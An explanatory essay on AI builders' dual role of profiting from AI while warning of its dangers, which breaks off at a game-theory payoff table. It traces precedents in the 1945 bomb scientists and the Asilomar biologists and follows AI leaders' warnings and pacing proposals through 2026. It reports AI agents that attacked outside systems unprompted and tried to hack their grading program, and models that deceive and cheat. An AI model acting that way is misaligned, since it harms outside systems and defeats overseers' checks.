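# Scientists' Dual Role in AI: Building and Profiting from the Technology While Warning of Its Risks

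## What the dual role is and where it came from

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, filed to sell its shares to the public. In the filing, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Three weeks later it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

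People in the dual role build or profit from a technology and also warn publicly that it may do severe harm. Many leaders of frontier AI companies (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) do both. Several of them signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI echoed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

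A share filing alone is weak evidence of the dual role, because a company selling shares in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list is still long, filling 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders also presented the company as part of the remedy for the danger it described, writing to prospective shareholders that they had started it largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

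A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or standing, could distort a professional judgement. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one whenever she chooses between that company's drug and a rival's, even if she always chooses well. Having a conflict of interest therefore does not show whether someone is honest.

Being in the dual role overlaps with having a conflict of interest, but they are not the same. People in the dual role nearly always have a conflict of interest. A professor who takes a company's money and says the risks of AI are overblown has one too, but he is not in the dual role because he isn't warning of any risks. A conflict of interest can also bias people in either direction. A company leader might play down the danger to protect sales, or play it up to make the product seem powerful.

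### Five kinds of speaker

"AI experts warn" can refer to people in very different positions.

- Company leaders know what their unreleased models can do and what the firm plans next; they usually have the largest fortunes at stake, and a warning that people believe may bring them lawsuits and regulation.
- Researchers employed by the companies know their own part of the work in detail; they have a salary, shares and the regard of their colleagues at stake.
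- Academics with industry money or posts know the science and, through the tie, some of what happens inside a company; they could lose funding, a second income or access to computing power.
- People who have left know what they saw up to the day they went, and that knowledge ages fast; they have given up a salary but may still own shares, and some have a new organisation or a public reputation to build.
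- Experts with no industry tie know what the companies publish and what they can test from outside; no company pays them, though they too have grants, standing and an audience to think of.

Leaving a company does not end a person's stake in it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) expected the share sale to create thousands of paper millionaires among Anthropic's current and former employees. Each of the seven co-founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep a holding worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Somebody who resigns in protest but keeps the shares has therefore given up less than the resignation suggests and still profits from the technology.

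People also move between these positions, sometimes within a year or two, so the relevant position is the one the speaker held when giving the warning.

### Why the warnings come from the builders

In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave a general reason why the same group of people so often creates a danger and warns of it. He argued that modern societies rely on science both to produce risks and to detect them. Unlike a flood, radiation and traces of pesticide in milk are invisible and tasteless, so people learn of them only through the instruments, measurements and theories that scientists supply. Scientists also made the reactor and the pesticide possible. The public therefore depends on experts to learn about the harm that expert work has done, even after it has stopped trusting them.

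Beck was writing about science as a whole. The chemist who formulates a pesticide and the toxicologist who finds it in milk are usually different people with different employers, and that separation helps considerably to keep both honest. In frontier AI, the same firm often builds the technology and studies its risks, since the company that trains a model can examine it before anyone else can. That makes AI a concentrated form of Beck's problem, though not the first.

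### The bomb scientists, 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists, at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, tried to influence what the government did with the bombs. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck finished a secret memorandum, *The Franck Report*. In it, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware, and said that this knowledge gave them a duty to speak.

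They argued that only international agreement could keep the United States safe. Secrecy would fail because physicists everywhere already understood the basic facts. Controlling the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union was almost sure to find some on its own territory. A larger stockpile would fail because a rival who felt outgunned would be tempted to strike first without warning. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any military use.

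The Chicago scientists expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. That was about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They were less accurate about the weapon itself, thinking that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist in ten years. The first test, in New Mexico five weeks later, had roughly that force. Their laboratory worked mainly on reactors and plutonium while other people designed the bomb at Los Alamos, and insiders can lack knowledge of work done elsewhere in their own project.

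Franck and colleagues also answered the objection that it was strange for the people who had started the work to shrink from its result. They wrote that they had built the bomb quickly because they feared Germany would build one first. By the summer Germany had surrendered, and *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, the day after the test, took that change as its starting point. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had sat on Franck's committee, and 69 co-signers asked the President not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had first published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

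People who signed Szilard's petition may have faced retaliation. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, took the titles mainly from two lists in the same government file. The lists sorted many of the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when people left the project. Dannen thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials drew up the lists to retaliate.

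Other scientists on the project disagreed with the Chicago group. The Scientific Panel (1945) consisted of four senior physicists who advised the government, including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 16 June they wrote that they recognised an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives. They too wanted the other Allies, including Russia, to be told about the bomb before it was used. Within two months of the Franck committee finishing its memorandum, the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

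People now compare AI executives' warnings to this history. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told the television station Denver7 that the warnings were "a lot like what we were hearing out of New Mexico" before the bomb fell. In fact, the organised warnings came from Chicago and were secret, and the head of the New Mexico laboratory argued the other side.

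### The biologists, 1974 to 1976

The second precedent is closer to AI because it involved money. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that they could cut and join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. They used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried that an altered strain might escape and spread.

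In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked researchers throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They could not legally enforce the request, but researchers everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

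The pause lasted seven months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow it. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records that the organisers invited mostly people who did this research or planned to, plus experts on its hazards, and that 21 of those present were from the news media. The participants voted by show of hands. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions had four levels, from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from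 highly dangerous microbes.

In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. The historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, found that Niels Reimers, Stanford's licensing manager, knew the two men had a potential conflict of interest. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers wrote to a colleague about how it would look to file for a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Cohen said that the university had taken the initiative and that he would gain nothing personally. Most participants did not know about the application, but Paul Berg, who chaired the conference, did, and he feared that publicity about it would derail the talks on safety.

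Boyer spoke on the first evening, according to the programme for the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Fourteen months later, in April 1976, he and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make medicines by the new method. Genentech's *Our Founders* recounts that Swanson asked for ten minutes of Boyer's time and the two talked for three hours. Yi reports that Boyer had been thinking about producing insulin this way as early as 1974.

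This does not prove that Boyer or Cohen signed the letter in bad faith. They had asked for a halt to the type of experiment that had made their names, an unusual step for someone seeking profit. But the episode shows that a scientist can be sincerely concerned about a technology while planning to profit from it, and that the colleagues who had to weigh the concern did not hear about the plan. The objection reached officials only later, at a public hearing in June 1976 on the safety rules that the National Institutes of Health was drafting. There the biologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that the researchers shaping the rules might seem to have a vested interest in them, and he suggested bringing in people from outside science.

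### What carries over to AI

The most direct parallel between these earlier cases and AI is the gap in knowledge. In 1945, in 1974 and now, the people nearest to the work saw a danger before anyone else could and were best placed to report it. Insiders also disagree now as they did then, so closeness to a technology does not settle what to do about it. Franck's committee and Oppenheimer's panel had both worked on the bomb, yet they gave the government opposite advice within a week of each other.

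The comparison with the atomic bomb does not extend to money. The bomb project had no shares for its scientists to hold, because taxpayers paid for it and the government was its only customer. The scientists' warnings went to officials in a handful of classified copies, so they could not have raised anyone's share price. An AI executive's warning reaches customers, investors and future employees as well as legislators. The Chicago scientists were also asking for a decision that belonged to the President, whereas the head of an AI company can delay a training run on their own authority, even if this helps the company's competitors.

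The biologists are a closer parallel on money but a weaker one on the pause. AI researchers have claimed them as a model, and in January 2017 more than 100 people met at the conference centre the biologists had used to draw up principles for AI. But the pause of 1974 covered two kinds of experiment that any competent biologist could recognise, and researchers could do other work in the meantime. It also came before there was anything to sell. Business Today reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion from its models in the first half of 2026, and a slowdown would delay the successors to those models. People now propose to slow general gains in capability, which come from many small improvements at once. Nobody has defined these as precisely as the biologists defined the forbidden plasmids, the small rings of DNA they used to carry foreign genes into bacteria.

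Safety rules that define a risk narrowly can be bypassed. The rules that followed Asilomar covered the risks of putting natural animal and viral genes into bacteria. Boyer had seen breaches of the rules derail other people's projects, and he did not want to work in a maximum-containment laboratory. Genentech therefore had chemists build an artificial insulin gene from scratch, which Yi writes bypassed the rules altogether.

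## What AI builders have said and done, 2014 to 2026

Several founders of today's frontier AI companies warned about AI before they had their own AI companies. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He had already invested in DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in January of that year. Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on the field, not for a return.

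In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on AI. The signers asked for more research on making AI safe and beneficial as well as powerful. Musk signed it and gave the institute $10 million for such research. The physicist Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's three founders, who by then worked for Google, also signed. The signers did not ask anybody to slow AI development, so a company could support the letter without changing its plans.

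Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ten months later he, Elon Musk and other founders launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. They presented it as a safer place to develop the technology than an ordinary company, because it would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

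That arrangement lasted a little over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Musk had left the board in 2018. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with former colleagues in 2021. Amodei recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he came into AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and that by 2016 he was working on the risks of AI.

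### Three warnings in ten weeks, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and every important developer to take part, and they asked governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. Musk signed, along with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

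Musk registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter he signed calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems stronger than GPT-4, although people often say he founded the company after signing. He announced the company, xAI, in July, during the proposed pause, and it released a chatbot called Grok in November. This did not break the letter's terms, since Grok's first model was weaker than GPT-4. But a pause would have given new companies time to catch up, and people who saw Musk's name on the letter did not know he was starting one.

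Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google, where he had worked since it bought his small company in 2013. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Hinton was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he gave up less by leaving than a researcher in mid-career would have.

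On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It held that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, on a par with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio, as well as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

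The sentence does not call for a pause, a law or any duty for companies, which helps explain how chief executives who had not signed the March letter could sign it. Their firms were expanding fast. In January, Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Anthropic had announced $450 million in new funding a week before the statement was published.

According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei told a Senate committee in July 2023 that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale", above all in biology, and asked for a system of testing and auditing. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in his company, Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 because of his concerns, writing that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The same month he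 joined Anthropic, where he was still helping to build frontier AI.

### January to July 2026

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage unless people acted quickly and well (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). He called the coming years a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He wrote in the essay that he aimed to map the risks and begin a battle plan against them, and that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

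Amodei also set himself apart from people who were more alarmed, some of whom, he wrote, had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". At this point he still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it down substantially, was untenable because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that Amodei was posing as a sensible moderate while treating two unequal errors as though they were equal.

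The essay committed Anthropic to little that was new. Amodei described work the company was already doing, such as training its Claude models on a written account of their values and studying what happens inside them. Most of his other proposals were for governments, including laws requiring AI companies to disclose more and tighter controls on chips sold to China. Within three weeks, Anthropic had raised another $30 billion from investors.

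Three days before that funding announcement, on 9 February, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team and shared his letter to colleagues on X. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that he saw danger from AI and also from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at the company. Many commentators concluded that Anthropic had compromised on safety. The letter is weak evidence for that, because Sharma did not describe a particular decision or say what he wanted the company to do differently, so outsiders could not tell exactly what he was resigning over.

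Amodei's position hardened in June. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* creature who takes a whole day to say hello. Anthropic had until then mostly asked for transparency laws, but Amodei now wanted mandatory outside testing and an agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. As evidence that such risks were real, he cited Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide. The company offered significant funding for its separate plan to help people who lose their jobs to AI, but the safety rules would bind it only if lawmakers passed them.

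In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put the later total at more than 1,300. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress could speed up until people no longer understand or control the result. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

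The request was narrower than the March 2023 letter. The signers asked for the option to slow down later, but did not propose slowing down in July 2026 or promise anything on behalf of their employers. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the companies could do more by themselves, and said he would like them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

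The signatories had changed since 2023 and now included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several Anthropic co-founders. Anthropic publicly backed the petition, as Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI also posted its support, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Fist and Khan. Because management had signed too, the petition is hard to read as a staff revolt.

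### Pachocki and Coxon, September 2026

Over the summer, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked outside computer systems during a test at OpenAI, though nobody had told them to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its investigation of the incident in late August. Most of the September warnings referred to the incident or to the speed of AI's progress since the spring.

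Jakub Pachocki (2026), the scientist in charge of OpenAI's research, opened *An Alien Mind*, dated 6 September, with a night in mid-2023. His team had just seen results that convinced him they could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI went on to build those machines and sell access to them.

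Pachocki's main claim was that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, and monitoring means checking what it does. He also feared that a few people with powerful computers could gain extreme power by doing work that once took thousands of experts. He said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until companies shared safety standards.

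According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself as needed. That is a stronger promise than the July statement, though "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when that is. Pachocki also said that OpenAI could not do it alone, and that enforcing formal safety standards would take international coordination. Three days before Pachocki published, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable model. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, the company reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday on the day he published, so Pachocki was asking for restraint while describing a speed-up in his own department.

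Two days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He said he had assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

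In his resignation post on X, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said this was not a marketing stunt and that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon does not call himself a whistleblower, because he was not revealing company secrets. He says he was repeating in public what AI researchers tell each other in private.

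Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before Coxon. Coxon's post still drew more than 115 million views in about a day. Coming after the summer's events, it reached people who had ignored the earlier warnings.

Two current Anthropic employees answered Coxon the same evening, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed their replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly heading towards one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that human extinction or something similarly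 bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

These replies are better evidence about Anthropic than Coxon's own post, because Coxon had been there only briefly. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) gives roughly four months, while Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) says less than two, citing a commentator who had traced a photograph of him at a July conference. Hubinger and Marks ran teams at the company and were writing about their own colleagues while still employed there. But Marks's remark about seniority is an impression, and neither man's post shows how he reached his estimate. Axios called the warnings impossible to validate but urged officials to take them seriously.

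Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, or became his outright. He said this to show that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, according to RedState.

### Who helped Coxon spread his warning

Critics soon asked how Coxon, who had almost no online following, had reached so many people. Townhall, a conservative outlet, noted that the Wall Street Journal had an exclusive feature on him and that three AI safety campaigners reposted his announcement within fifteen minutes. It also reported that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for strict AI regulation. But Moskovitz is also an investor in Anthropic, which Coxon was attacking, so the scholarship does not point to one clear motive. Townhall conceded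 that none of this necessarily disproved Coxon's claims.

In late September, Pirate Wires, a publication covering technology and politics, made a more specific accusation. It had obtained an email of 9 September in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for Coxon. Two unnamed people with direct knowledge said the firm was working with him. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to RedState, the firm had arranged in advance for Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares to give interviews at the same time. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

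Coxon has denied that anyone organised the announcement for him. When the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties, he replied "Not at all". He later told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He did say he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. He told Hindustan Times that he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice, and that they quickly amplified what he wrote.

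The email does not contradict what Coxon told the Post, since the firm wrote it the day after he announced his resignation. If the firm did book Soares in advance, it knew the announcement was coming, though it could have learned that from someone other than Coxon. But his answer to Baier, "Not at all," was at best too sweeping. Baier asked about third parties in general, and by Coxon's own account he had taken advice from people in the AI safety community and recruited others to spread the post.

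The argument over publicity bears much more on how Coxon presented himself than on what he reported. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* noted that Pirate Wires had not established that he made up his warnings. Coxon's central claim was that people inside the companies hold these fears, and named insiders have confirmed it. Studying his media appearances could not settle whether the fears are justified.

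### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown himself in a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He did not name Coxon, though he later said he agreed with him more than he disagreed.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, including at Anthropic. The second was that the agents that attacked outside systems had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He worried that a more capable swarm with the same flaws might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, doing perhaps hundreds of billions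 of dollars of damage, though he did not claim that this one had been dangerous. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so they would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those failures directly, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a substantive reason for changing his position, because he identifies a use for the extra time. It also implies that the best time to slow down is when the models are already worth a great deal of money.

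Anthropic committed to the first of three steps, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have so that they could independently check whether the company kept its safety promises. The second step was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei thought some of this legally difficult, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that it would need the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The third step was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

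Infobae, an Argentine news site, pointed out a gap in this plan. Anthropic had promised to let itself be watched, but not to slow down. Every part of the plan that would reduce speed depended on a rival, Washington or Beijing acting first. The site credited Amodei with admitting in writing that he had changed his mind, and accepted his reasoning that a company that slows down alone gives its advantage to the others. It concluded that until there were agreements to slow down, Anthropic would keep training at the speed of the race while being watched.

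The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raised a problem with the last step. Amodei had compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The evaluators in Amodei's first step are one possible solution because they could inspect the work from inside, but a government would have to let them in.

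Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when the essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a share sale on the way. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The release did not contradict the essay, which had said that pacing did not mean halting model training, but it shows how much ordinary business the proposal allowed.

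### Three endorsements

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all spoke in favour of the essay within two days, but they did not all agree to the same thing. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes all three.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that this had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Hassabis made no new commitment, but said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", that the details still needed work, and that it fitted Google DeepMind's recent call for a body to set standards across the industry.

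Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He did not back any specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The same outlet noted that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

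That qualification removes most of what Musk had endorsed. Amodei's first concern was that companies were using AI internally to build better AI, and holding back a public release does not stop this. A company could fully comply with Musk's version and still go through recursive self-improvement as fast as its computers allowed.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia rejected a broad slowdown and argued for safeguards that let development continue, Asianet Newsable reported. Zuckerberg's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned Coxon's claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Like the companies that warn of AI's risks, Meta and Nvidia have commercial interests at stake, and a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales.

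### "Part 2"

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Part 2* he repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believed companies can build it safely. But he now thought that this was the most treacherous part of AI's development and that everyone needed to slow down enough to get through it. He admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy of setting an example from the front, since being ahead lets a company pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

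This time Anthropic was to change its own work without waiting for anyone else. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also began testing a rule that it will not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable until 14 days after training ends, although safety and security research may go ahead. Amodei called this wait a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also started to confine the training of its most sensitive models to computers with strictly limited access.

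The larger measures again depended on others. One of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation would make every frontier company, including Anthropic, wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of that minimum. Amodei's reasoning about competition explains the difference, since a company that waits three months may lose its lead unless its rivals wait too. By that reasoning, 14 days is roughly the longest wait Anthropic was willing to risk alone.

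Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objected that nobody outside the company can see when the wait begins or ends, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capability and which as safety. The distinction matters because a model helping with safety research is often improving the same code and training methods that make the next model stronger. The outside evaluators Anthropic has started to admit could in principle check both points, if their access is as wide as Amodei promised in September.

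Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed much of the plan but wanted Amodei to say, as others had asked him to, whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it. If so, his only objection to a pause is the difficulty of getting everyone to agree, and he could say what agreement would satisfy him. If not, he thinks continuing is better even when nobody else is racing, and fear of falling behind is not his whole reason. Amodei's reasons in *Part 2* included the benefits of AI as well as the danger of authoritarian states, so he appears to hold the second view at least in part.

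Amodei made one promise that did not depend on rivals or governments. If Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop". Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had not explained why he believed Anthropic could build it safely, or why he expected to find out in time if he was wrong.

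## Why people build what they say they fear

In the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon addressed why people who believe AI could kill everyone keep building it. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the danger, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed the whole thread in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in English in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). He said they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

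Company leaders and employees defend their work in much the same way. They also argue that a careful company in the lead can set standards for the rest, that safety researchers need the strongest models, that the benefits of AI are too large to give up, and that democracies must develop powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Each argument has some merit, but several justify much less than what the companies do.

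### Others will build it anyway

The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing blamed competitive pressure for the companies' reluctance to slow down alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the AI race because he believes it would happen without him.

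This reasoning can be sincere, though it can sound like an excuse. An example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a company in its own judgment, counting profit, influence and the danger of a disaster.

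| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

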